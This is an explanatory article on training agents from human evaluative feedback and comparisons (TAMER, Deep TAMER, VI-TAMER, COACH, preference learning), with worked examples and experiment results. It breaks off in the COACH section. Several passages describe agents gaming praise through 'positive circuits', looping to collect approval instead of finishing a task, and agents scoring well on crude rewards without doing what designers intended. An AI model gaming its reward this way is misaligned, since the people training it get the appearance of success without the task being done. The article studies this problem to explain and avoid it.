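# Training agents with explicit human feedback: TAMER, COACH, preference learning and what they ask of users

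## Training an agent by judging what it does

An artificial agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, can learn a task from a person, called the trainer, who watches it and judges its behaviour. The trainer may press one button for good and another for bad, or look at two short clips and pick the better one. Such judgements are called explicit feedback because the trainer gives them deliberately, to teach or rate the agent. A rating of recent behaviour as good or bad, usually expressed as a positive or negative number, is called evaluative feedback. Two well-known methods, TAMER (2009) and COACH (2017), learn from evaluative feedback, while preference learning uses comparisons.

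### Why judge at all

Designers usually specify a learning agent's task with a reward function, a rule that gives each step a number. In reinforcement learning, the agent searches by trial and error for behaviour that makes the sum of those numbers large. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but housework has no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. A crude approximation is easier to write, but an agent can often score well on it without doing what its designer wanted.

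A person could instead show the agent what to do, but they must be able to perform the task and control the agent while doing so. Knox and Stone (2009), who introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give examples where this is difficult, such as robots with more moving parts than a simple interface can handle, and simulated helicopter flight, where the human must become an expert pilot before giving a useful demonstration. Verbal advice is also limited, because a trainer can sometimes see that the agent did badly without knowing why, and then has no rule to offer.

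A trainer who judges an agent only needs to watch it, tell good behavior from bad, and send a signal that a computer can convert to a number. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot play at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. An agent might therefore become better at the task than the person who taught it. Animal training gives some reason to think that simple signals can teach complex behavior. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people have used such signals to teach animals to guide the blind and to find mines in the ocean.

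The drawback is that each button press gives the agent very little information. Pressing "bad" rules out one action but doesn't show the right one, as a demonstration would. How well the agent learns therefore depends heavily on how much it can extract from each judgement.

### States, actions and what they are worth

A robot vacuum crossing a living room makes a series of decisions. At each step, its *state* is everything about the situation that matters for the next decision, such as its position, what lies ahead and how full the battery is. It takes an *action*, such as turning left, and arrives in a new state. Its *policy*, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions, and π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. If there is a reward function, the robot also receives a *reward*, r, at each step.

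The reward for a single step is a poor guide to whether the action was wise, since the consequences may come much later. The *action value*, Q, takes them in. It is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then } \pi\,\right]$$

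The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over chance events. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones, and when γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The *advantage* measures an action against the agent's own habits. It is the action value minus the average action value in that state, where the average gives each action the weight that the policy gives it:

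$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(s,a')\,Q^{\pi}(s,a')$$

The term after the minus sign is the value of the state. A positive advantage means the action is better than what the agent does on average in that state.

Now the vacuum meets a rug with a loose fringe that jams its brush. It can cross the rug, stop in front of it, or go round. Suppose the action values are 0 for crossing, which jams the brush; 5 for stopping, which leaves half the floor dirty but the machine intact; and 10 for going round, which gets the room clean. Suppose also that the vacuum already behaves well everywhere else and does not return to the rug, so these values stay the same whatever it tends to do there. (MacGlashan and colleagues reason about three ranked actions under much the same assumptions, without the numbers.) The owner knows roughly how the options compare, but the vacuum has only the owner's judgements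 to go on.

Although the action values are fixed, an action's advantage depends on what the agent usually does. Stopping is better than usual for a vacuum that nearly always drives onto the rug, and worse than usual for one that nearly always goes around it.

### From clicker training to reward signals

The idea of teaching by signals of approval comes from animal training. In clicker training, as *Social learning in dog training* (2015) describes it, the trainer lets the dog behave spontaneously and clicks when it does something worth keeping. The click reinforces the behaviour because the dog has learned to associate it with food. The trainer shapes what the dog does by reinforcing closer and closer approximations to the goal. Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000), in *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*, built the technique into software for virtual creatures, and *Integrated learning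 for interactive synthetic characters* describes an animated dog that people could train to act on sound cues. These agents were made for entertainment, and Knox and Stone remark that nobody measured the simulated dog's learning against an explicit performance standard.

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report on five months in 2000 spent training a software agent of that name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic or introducing two users to each other, and anyone present could reward or punish it by typing a command. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm took these signals as its reward. Over 63,123 actions Cobot received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. It learned the preferences of users who had clear ones. Yet its average reward fell over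 the period, which would normally mean that an agent is getting worse. Isbell and colleagues suggest instead that people grew bored with actions they had once liked, and that satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested the same assumption in a simulated kitchen. Eighteen participants taught a virtual robot to bake a cake by sending it numbers between −1 and 1, which the algorithm again handled as ordinary reward. All but one succeeded, but many also tried to use the signal to point out which object the robot should pick up next, which the algorithm could not represent. In a follow-up under the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept such guidance, and its learning improved on several measures.

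Ordinary reward poses a further difficulty because an agent maximises the sum. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier findings of "positive reward cycles", in which the agent settles into unintended behaviour that keeps earning praise. If the owner presses "good" each time the vacuum stops short of the rug, the vacuum could collect more praise by backing up and stopping again than by cleaning the room. The owner could avoid this by planning the feedback to leave no such loophole, but that would mean designing a reward function again.

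### Three readings of a judgement

The methods that followed each start from a different account of what a trainer's judgement means.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats the trainer's judgement as a label on the action itself. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already thought about the action's long-term effects. When the owner approves of the vacuum stopping at the rug, they have already considered that stopping saves the brush, so the vacuum does not have to wait to see the result. This greatly eases credit assignment, the problem of deciding which earlier actions a piece of feedback refers to. A trainer's "good" refers to the last few moments, while a reward at the end of a task might be due to anything the agent did since the start. A TAMER agent therefore learns to predict the label and takes the action with the highest prediction.

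Later authors have disagreed about how to describe what TAMER learns. Christiano and colleagues count it among the methods that learn a reward function, while Zhang and colleagues class it with those that interpret feedback as a value, roughly the Q-value under the policy the trainer has in mind. Both descriptions can fit because the agent does not add up future labels. It acts as though the discount factor γ were 0, in which case Q reduces to the immediate reward.

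COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, treats a judgement as a comment on improvement. "Good" means "better than what you usually do here", and the amount by which an action is better is called its advantage. An owner might praise the vacuum for stopping while it still has the habit of driving onto the rug, and scold it for stopping once it has learned to go round. The praise and the scolding would contradict each other if the judgement were a fixed label on the action. MacGlashan and colleagues chose to interpret feedback as advantage after an experiment in which people's feedback on the same step depended on how the learner had behaved before. Knox and Stone had earlier suspected, but not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and they recommended a learning algorithm that can follow a changing target.

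Preference learning treats the judgement as evidence about a hidden reward function. The owner watches two clips, one in which the vacuum stops at the rug and one in which it crosses, and picks the first. Christiano and colleagues assume that people choose as if they were adding up a reward over each clip, though they could not write that reward down, and that they usually pick the clip with the larger sum. The method uses many such choices to estimate the reward function. The agent then trains on this estimate, called a reward model, by reinforcement learning, as it would on a game score. The trainer never has to say which action in a clip made the difference. The agent has to take later consequences into account again, because the reward model scores only single steps.

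The choice between these readings has practical effects. MacGlashan and colleagues ran several algorithms on simulated feedback. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, whether an algorithm converged depended critically on whether it received the kind of feedback it assumed.

### Explicit and naturally occurring feedback

People also react to machines without meaning to teach them. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of scowling at a robot vacuum. The scowl is naturally occurring feedback, which is evidence about an agent's performance in what people do or show anyway during a task. It takes no extra effort from the user, but Cui and colleagues expect it to be less informative than explicit feedback over the same period, and perhaps harder to interpret.

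Whether feedback is explicit depends on the person's intention, so the same signal can be explicit or naturally occurring. A smile is explicit feedback if an experimenter has asked the participant to teach the agent by smiling, but naturally occurring if the participant has no idea that the agent could learn from it. Cui and colleagues therefore told their participants only that they were recording reactions for research. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe a similar, older classification in which explicit feedback is what an observer gives consciously. They find it helpful but broad, and propose nine dimensions of their own. One of their running examples is a household robot that has to learn where its new owners keep things. An owner who tells the robot "wrong shelf" is giving explicit feedback. An owner who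 moves a cup because she wants it elsewhere may not be thinking of the robot, but the robot can still learn from the cup's new position.

Much of the literature calls naturally occurring feedback "implicit feedback", and a reader has to be careful with that phrase because authors use it for several other things:

- **A trainer's silence.** Someone who is there to teach and presses nothing may be approving, disapproving or distracted. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues (2015), who could change what silence meant by changing the instructions to the trainers. Silence of this sort belongs with explicit feedback, since it has a meaning only within a teaching session.
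- **Weaker signs of approval.** LambdaMOO users could "hug" or "spank" Cobot as well as reward or punish it. Isbell and colleagues called the hugs and spanks implicit and gave them smaller numbers.
- **Clicks and other logged actions.** Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply the term to clicks, copies and skips in the use of language models. In their model a user copies an answer only if two things hold: the user likes it and is also inclined to act on it. An answer that nobody copied may therefore have been a good one. People copy useful facts into a document, but they rarely copy a pleasant conversation.

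*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses "implicit" for feedback contained in people's messages to a chatbot, such as requests for clarification. This is naturally occurring feedback in the ordinary sense.

A thumbs-up in a chat product is a borderline case of explicit feedback. The user presses it deliberately to rate the answer, but does so in passing while trying to get something done, much as people in LambdaMOO rewarded Cobot in the middle of a conversation. Wang and colleagues instead classify feedback by whether users have to interrupt what they are doing, and they list "liking" an answer next to copying and sharing it. Their worry about uncopied answers also applies to the thumbs-up, since a user who presses nothing may have been happy with the answer.

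## TAMER: predicting what the trainer will approve

Knox and Stone write Ĥ(s, a) for the approval that a TAMER agent predicts for action a in state s, and H for the trainer's real response, which the agent has to infer from button presses. Learning to predict a number from labelled examples is supervised learning, so a designer can use almost any supervised method that can take in examples one at a time and adapt as the trainer's standards change.

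### The training loop

In the version that Knox and Stone published in 2009, the agent goes through the same cycle at every time step:

1. It reads the signal h that the trainer has sent since the last step, for example +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad".
2. If h is not zero, it subtracts the approval it had predicted for its last action from h. The difference is the error, and the agent corrects its prediction by a fraction of it.
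3. If h is zero, it leaves its predictions alone.
4. It observes the new state and predicts the trainer's approval for every action available there.
5. It takes the action with the highest prediction and waits for the next step.

Knox and Stone used a simple model in which predicted approval is a weighted sum of features. Features are numbers that describe a state and an action, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. If **f**(s, a) is the list of features and **w** the list of weights, then Ĥ(s, a) = **w** · **f**(s, a), and each press changes the weights by

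$$\mathbf{w}\leftarrow \mathbf{w}+\alpha\,\big[\,h-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(s,a)\,\big]\,\mathbf{f}(s,a)$$

The term in square brackets is the error. The step size α, a small positive number, sets how far a single press moves the prediction. Similar situations share features, so a press at one rug also changes the predictions for other rugs.

The robot vacuum is again in front of the rug with the loose fringe. To keep the arithmetic simple, each of its three actions has its own feature, so each weight is the predicted approval for crossing, stopping or going round. All three weights start at 0, and α is 0.5.

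| Arrival at the rug | Action | Owner's signal | Prediction before | Error | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cross | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Second | Stop | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Third | Stop | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

On the first arrival the three actions tie, and the vacuum happens to cross. On the second, crossing is now predicted below 0, while stopping and going round still tie at 0. The vacuum stops, and the owner, glad that the brush is safe, presses "good". On the third, the vacuum stops again, but the owner now wants the other half of the floor cleaned and presses "bad". This press changes the prediction more than the earlier ones did because it contradicts what the model had learned. Going round, still at 0, now has the highest prediction, so the vacuum tries it on the fourth arrival. If the owner presses neither button, the predictions stay the same,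 and the vacuum keeps going round because the other two are below 0.

The vacuum found the right action without making a random move. Reinforcement learning agents usually need some random moves to discover better actions, but Knox and Stone found that a TAMER agent could do without them in their tasks, because the trainer's disapproval lowers the predicted approval for a bad action until another action ranks higher. This only works if the trainer knows that a better action exists. If the owner had kept praising the vacuum for stopping, it would never have gone round. The predictions can be quite inaccurate as long as they rank the actions as the trainer would.

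The rule about silence allows for trainers who are distracted or already satisfied. In experiments that Knox and Stone reported in 2014, the agent instead updates its model at every step and labels steps without feedback as 0. If the trainer stops praising an action, the model's prediction for that action then drifts back towards 0.

### Matching a press to a moment

People take time to react, so their feedback may refer to an action the agent has already finished. This hardly matters if several seconds pass between actions. Knox and Stone judged that a trainer cannot label actions one by one when there are several per second, so the agent has to divide each piece of feedback among its recent actions.

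It does so with a probability distribution p over the trainer's reaction delay. Knox and Stone assume that each press is aimed at exactly one time step, and they define a step's credit as the probability that it was the target. For a step that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, the credit is

$$c_i=\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i}p(x)\,dx$$

The credits add up to 1. The distribution gives no weight to delays under 0.2 seconds, because people cannot respond that fast.

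One of their test tasks, Mountain Car, shows how this works. A simulated car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. It takes an action about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, which gives a density of 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second. If the press comes just as a step ends, the four latest steps receive these credits:

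| Time before the press | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The action under way at the moment of the press therefore gets no credit. The agent multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds the results, and applies the update formula to the blend. Suppose it had predicted approvals of 0.4, 0 and 0.2 for the three steps that share the credit, from the most recent to the oldest. The blended prediction is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.175. A press of "good" then gives an error of 0.825, and the steps with more credit have more influence on the correction. Knox and Stone admit that the assumption of a single target will sometimes be wrong, but they expect little harm because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps.

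Their later version reverses this. It adds up each step's share of every press that might refer to it and uses the total as that step's label. Two quick presses then count for more than one, so a trainer with only two keys can still express strong approval.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris in the 2009 experiments, and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car. Each trainer had one key for positive feedback and one for negative. Knox and Stone told the trainers what counted as success but nothing about how the agent learned, and the agent never received the game's score.

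In Tetris, the agent chose where each falling piece should land. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, lists 22 features of the board, including the height of each column and the number of holes. The agent predicted the trainer's approval of a placement from how it would change these features. Pieces came at less than one per second, so trainers could judge each placement separately and the agent did not have to divide credit among several placements.

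By the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Of the earlier programs Knox and Stone found that learned without a human, the closest in speed took about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Five trainers were versed in AI and four had no training in computer science. Both groups succeeded, but they were too small to compare.

The agents then stopped improving, far below the best programs. Policy search tries many settings of a playing rule over whole games and keeps those that score well. One policy search program averaged 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, and another averaged 348,895 after 5,000. Neither had learned anything in the few games the TAMER agents took to reach their peak. Knox and Stone took the figures for other programs from the literature, and their count of three games excludes two practice runs that each trainer had first.

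It is less clear why the TAMER agents stopped improving at about 66 lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The 2008 paper suggests instead that the learning method may have been the cause. Updating after each press with a constant step size had also failed in other Tetris programs, and a weighted sum of 22 features may be enough to describe a good strategy but too crude to predict a person's approval.

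On Mountain Car, Knox and Stone ran the comparison themselves. They compared the human-trained agents with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates action values from a coded reward, here −1 for every time step until the car reaches the top. They tuned one Sarsa agent to collect the most reward over 3 episodes (attempts at the hill) and another over 20. Each person trained three agents for 20 episodes apiece, and the results exclude each person's first agent as practice.

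On average, the TAMER agents did better than the first Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the second for the first five episodes and were about level with it afterwards. Their total over all 20 episodes was the best of the three. The lead was much smaller than in Tetris, but Sarsa used parameter settings found through a search of at least fifty rounds, which would not be available for a new task.

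The agents' performance depended heavily on the trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, so that background did not explain the difference.

Knox and Stone also report that their Tetris agent, unlike the comparable programs, did not lose what it had learned. They base this on an agent that one of them trained, because most participants stopped too early to show it. MacGlashan and colleagues later found, however, that a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, tended to forget earlier lessons under TAMER when its trainer taught it new ones.

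### Why praise does not add up

TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0 because the trainer has already weighed the later consequences. An agent that added up future praise instead could fall into a positive reward cycle, and a calculation for the vacuum shows at which discount factors this happens. Suppose that its model predicts an approval of 1 each time it stops in front of the rug and 0 each time it backs up. It can alternate between the two for ever. Or it can go round the rug and finish the room in ten steps, each with a predicted approval of 1, after which the job is over and there is no more praise. The two totals are

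$$\text{circling: }1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\qquad\qquad \text{finishing: }1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^9=\frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

| Discount factor γ | Circling | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 9.6 |
| 1 | no limit | 10 |

The vacuum earns praise at every step towards finishing and only at every other step when circling, yet circling earns a higher discounted total once γ passes a threshold somewhere between 0.9 and 0.95. Extra praise at the end would not fix this when γ is 1, because the total from circling grows without limit. When γ is 0, only the praise for the next step counts. The two first steps tie in this example, so one more press from the owner decides between them.

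Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such a loop a positive circuit and argue that people create these loops all the time because they praise more than they punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game also gave mostly praise. Thomaz and Breazeal had seen the same tendency in their simulated kitchen, where 16 of 18 participants gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was usually at its worst.

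To test how an agent that values future reward would respond to such feedback, Knox and Stone used the 19 Mountain Car trainers' approval models as the reward function for a reinforcement learning agent, varying only the discount factor γ. At γ = 1, the car ran out of time before reaching the top with all 19 models, the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of them. The failing agents collected more predicted approval than the successful ones, and the five that Knox and Stone watched at γ = 1 each repeated a cycle of movements.

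Knox and Stone point out that the trainers in this test had been teaching agents with γ = 0 and might have given different feedback to an agent that planned ahead. A further experiment therefore set the discount factor before training. Participants recruited online taught a simulated robot to navigate a maze of 30 squares, in which the shortest route took 19 moves. After exclusions, 42 people remained, divided among discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1.

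Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Some trainers adapted to the higher discount factors. At 0.99 and above, most trainers gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 approval models contained at least one positive circuit. With only seven to ten people in each group, the success rates are uncertain, but the trend agrees with the Mountain Car results.

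The problem also helps explain why earlier researchers had used low discount factors, a choice they did not remark on. When a programmer writes the reward function, the discount factor is rarely below 0.9, but Isbell and colleagues used 0.7 for Cobot, and Thomaz and Breazeal used 0.75 for the kitchen robot.

### Learning with a longer view

Setting γ to 0 makes more work for the trainer. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, concede that the trainer has to micromanage a TAMER agent. The agent learns what to do in each situation, but not the goal of the task. If someone puts a chair in the vacuum's usual path, its approval model may not help it find a way around, whereas an agent that knew the goal could plan another route.

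Making every signal negative would remove the circuits, since an agent that only loses points loses the fewest by finishing quickly. Knox and Stone (2014) reject this fix in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* because it assumes every way of ending the task is a success. The trainer could no longer teach the agent to avoid a bad ending, such as a fall down the stairs.

They instead changed what happens at the goal. In the maze experiment, each attempt had ended there, so reaching the goal cut the robot off from further praise and amounted to a penalty. In the new version, the robot moved from the goal straight back to the start, and its learning algorithm treated this as one more step in an endless task, so the robot could keep receiving praise.

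The algorithm, VI-TAMER, learns to predict approval as TAMER does but uses the prediction as a reward function. About 40 times per time step, it recalculates the discounted approval the robot can expect from each of the 30 squares. In an experiment with 107 participants, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Complete success was most common at 0.99, where agents in the original maze had done badly. Knox and Stone describe this as the first known case of successful learning from human feedback with such a high discount factor.

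They then tested whether the successful agents had learned more than a single route. In one test, each agent started in turn from ten squares off the best path. Of the 19 agents trained with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. In another, an obstacle blocked the usual route near the goal. Nine of those 19 agents found a way round it, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1 and none at lower values. Some agents may have visited the off-path squares during training, which would make the first test easier. The obstacle test is better evidence that considering long-term reward helped, since the usual route no longer worked.

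An algorithm can recalculate the value of every square in a 30-square maze, but not of every state in a large task, so in large tasks algorithms concentrate on states near the agent. Knox and Stone tried such local updates in the same maze with γ = 0.99, and the circling problem partly came back. The median robot took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 under full recalculation. They suspect that praise is again the reason. All squares start with a value of 0, and the trainer's feedback, which is mostly positive, raises the value of those the robot has already visited. The robot then prefers to stay near them and may never get close enough to the goal for the trainer to praise it there.

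### Adding a coded reward

Some tasks have a coded reward that defines success exactly but comes late, such as a win or loss at the end of a chess game, so agents learn from it slowly. Human feedback comes sooner, but trainers get bored, make mistakes and accept mediocre play.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the best way to combine human feedback with a coded reward. A person first trained a TAMER agent on Mountain Car. Its approval model stayed fixed while Sarsa(λ) learned from the coded reward over 500 episodes. They tried eight ways of letting the model influence Sarsa(λ), including adding predicted approval to the reward, using it as the starting point for the action values, and letting the TAMER agent choose some of the actions. They ran the tests with two approval models, one from a middling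 trainer and one from the best of the 19.

The most effective method brought in predicted approval only when the agent chose an action:

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\big[\,Q(s,a)+\beta\,\hat H(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here β is a weight that shrinks by 2% after every episode, so after 100 episodes it has fallen to 13% of its initial value. Early on, the agent does roughly what the trainer would approve of, and the coded reward gradually gains more influence over its choices. The action values Q still estimate coded reward alone. Praise affects which actions the agent tries but is never part of the sum that it maximises, so it cannot form a positive circuit there.

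This method collected more reward over the 500 episodes than Sarsa or the TAMER agent did alone, whichever approval model it used. Methods that altered Sarsa's starting values or its inputs mostly did badly, and using predicted approval as an extra input feature was worse than no human help. Knox and Stone noticed that the successful methods steered the agent gently and let the human influence fade.

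Most of the combinations that beat Sarsa's final performance after 500 episodes still did so when Sarsa had 1,000, so the gain was more than a faster start. But these results come from one simple task, and they depend on how the action values are initialised. Sarsa alone did best with optimistic starting values, while almost all the combinations worked better with pessimistic ones. If every action starts with too high a value, the ones the agent tries lose value first, so following the trainer's advice makes the recommended actions look worse than untried ones.

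### Deep TAMER

A weighted sum of hand-chosen features works if somebody has already decided what matters in a task, such as holes and column heights in Tetris. It works poorly on camera images or a video game screen, where no single pixel means much. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, which has many layers of adjustable weights and can learn its own features.

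Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling. The player moves a character up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The input was the two latest screens, 51,200 numbers in all. A network with that many inputs would normally need far more examples than a person can supply in a few minutes, and they dealt with this in two ways.

Before any human took part, the image-processing layers learned from screens of random play to compress a pair of screens into 100 numbers, from which a second network could reconstruct the pair. These layers then stayed fixed, so the trainer's feedback only had to adjust a much smaller network with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four possible actions.

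The agent also stored every piece of feedback, with the steps it might refer to, and learned from it repeatedly. Trainers pressed a button about once every 25 time steps. The agent updated immediately after each press, and every 10 steps it updated again from a random sample of stored feedback. Over 100 steps, it therefore made about four updates from new presses and ten from stored ones. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 presses.

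Credit assignment followed the earlier scheme with some changes. The range of possible delays was wider, from 0.2 to 4 seconds. The network also compared its prediction for each recent step with the press separately, instead of blending the steps first, and the credit c set how much each comparison counted:

$$\text{loss}=c\,\big[\hat H(s,a)-h\big]^2$$

Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent to play Bowling for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after about seven minutes, and by the end they had passed the average score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents finished with a better score than their trainer. The original TAMER, which five people trained on the same screens, learned nothing useful. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's score also learned nothing useful in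 15 minutes, and Warnell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such algorithms still played Bowling badly after 50 to 100 million steps.

Six people taught an agent to bowl better than they could, which supports the comparison with a sports coach. The results against the score-based algorithms are weaker evidence about human feedback in general. Warnell and colleagues chose Bowling because it is hard for those algorithms, probably because the score gives them so little to learn from. The 15 minutes also do not include the training of the image layers. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes, since nobody trained an agent with only the new network or only the stored feedback.

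Deep TAMER still treats a press as a fixed label on the action. This assumption matters more with replay, because the agent keeps learning from early presses throughout the session. If a trainer praises an action in the first minute and scolds the agent for it in the tenth, both judgements stay in the replay buffer and the network has to fit both.

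## COACH: treating feedback as a judgement of improvement

A trainer who praises an action early in a session and scolds the agent for it later may still be consistent, if they expect more as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, because it depends on the agent's current policy as well as on the action. They designed COACH to learn from this kind of feedback.

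Earlier researchers had often noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. This would make sense if trainers were judging improvement, since a well-trained agent has little left to improve. But tired trainers also give less feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for trainers praising a step after one history of behaviour and punishing the same step after another, which fatigue could not explain.

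### The virtual dog

Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, were asked to train a virtual dog to walk across a small grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, they rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50. The slider's labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side, "Do Nothing" at 0, and praise and treats on the positive side.

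Before they started, participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched an example. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares. Alright dogs avoided them but began by stepping left, away from the goal. Good dogs took the shortest permitted route. The dog's behaviour was actually fixed in advance, so it could not learn. It made the journey three times, the first two in its usual way and the third in the "alright" way, whichever type of dog it was. All participants therefore rated the same step left at the start of the third journey, and differed only in what they had already seen and heard about the dog.

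| First two journeys | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the step, while those who had seen an alright or good dog tended to punish it. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01). Fatigue might have pushed ratings towards 0, but it would not have changed their sign. The labels "bad", "alright" and "good" may also have influenced the ratings, since every participant had heard one as well as watching the dog.

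The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage. An alright dog that repeats its alright journey does what it usually does, so the advantage of its first step is about 0, but participants gave it −18.3. The dog that had been good was the only one that got worse, so it should have received the lowest ratings. It did not, although the difference between its ratings and the alright dog's was not significant. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, suggests that trainers become disappointed with a learner that shows no improvement and may punish it for staying the same. That would fit the alright dog, whose trainers wanted the fastest route and had already rated two slow journeys without changing its behaviour.

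### Why the advantage fits how trainers teach

Behaviour analysis, the study of how reinforcement changes behaviour, teaches trainers to praise a good action less as the learner adopts it, to match feedback strength to the size of the improvement, and to praise a half-good action while it is an improvement but punish it later. MacGlashan and colleagues show that feedback equal to the advantage fits all three practices.

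The robot vacuum at the rug has action values of 0 for crossing, 5 for stopping and 10 for going round. If it crosses with probability 0.9 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.05, the value of the state is 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.75, and the advantage of stopping is 5 − 0.75 = +4.25. If it instead goes round with probability 0.9 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.05, the value of the state is 9.25 and the advantage of stopping is −4.25. The table also includes a vacuum that usually stops.

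| Usual action (probability 0.9) | State value | Advantage of crossing | Advantage of stopping | Advantage of going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.75 | −0.75 | +4.25 | +9.25 |
| Stop | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Go round | 9.25 | −9.25 | −4.25 | +0.75 |

Praise for going round the rug shrinks from 9.25 to 0.75 as the vacuum adopts that behaviour, and would reach 0 if the vacuum always went round. While the vacuum still crosses the rug, going round earns more than twice as much praise as stopping. Stopping earns blame instead of praise once the vacuum has learned to go round.

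These habits are useful to the trainer. An owner whose praise tapers off can move gradually from training the vacuum to using it, without declaring the training finished. Trainers can use strong feedback to mark the lessons that matter most. Praise for a partial improvement gives the agent a direction to move in even when it has never tried the best action. Silence naturally corresponds to an advantage of 0, meaning that the action was about as good as usual, and a COACH agent that receives no feedback leaves its policy unchanged.

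### From the policy gradient to a button press

A TAMER agent learns to predict approval and derives its behaviour from the predictions. COACH changes the policy itself. The policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers, θ, and a policy-gradient algorithm moves these numbers in whichever direction increases ρ, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from the start of the task. A standard theorem gives that direction:

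$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho=\sum_{s,a} Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,d^{\pi}(s)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$$

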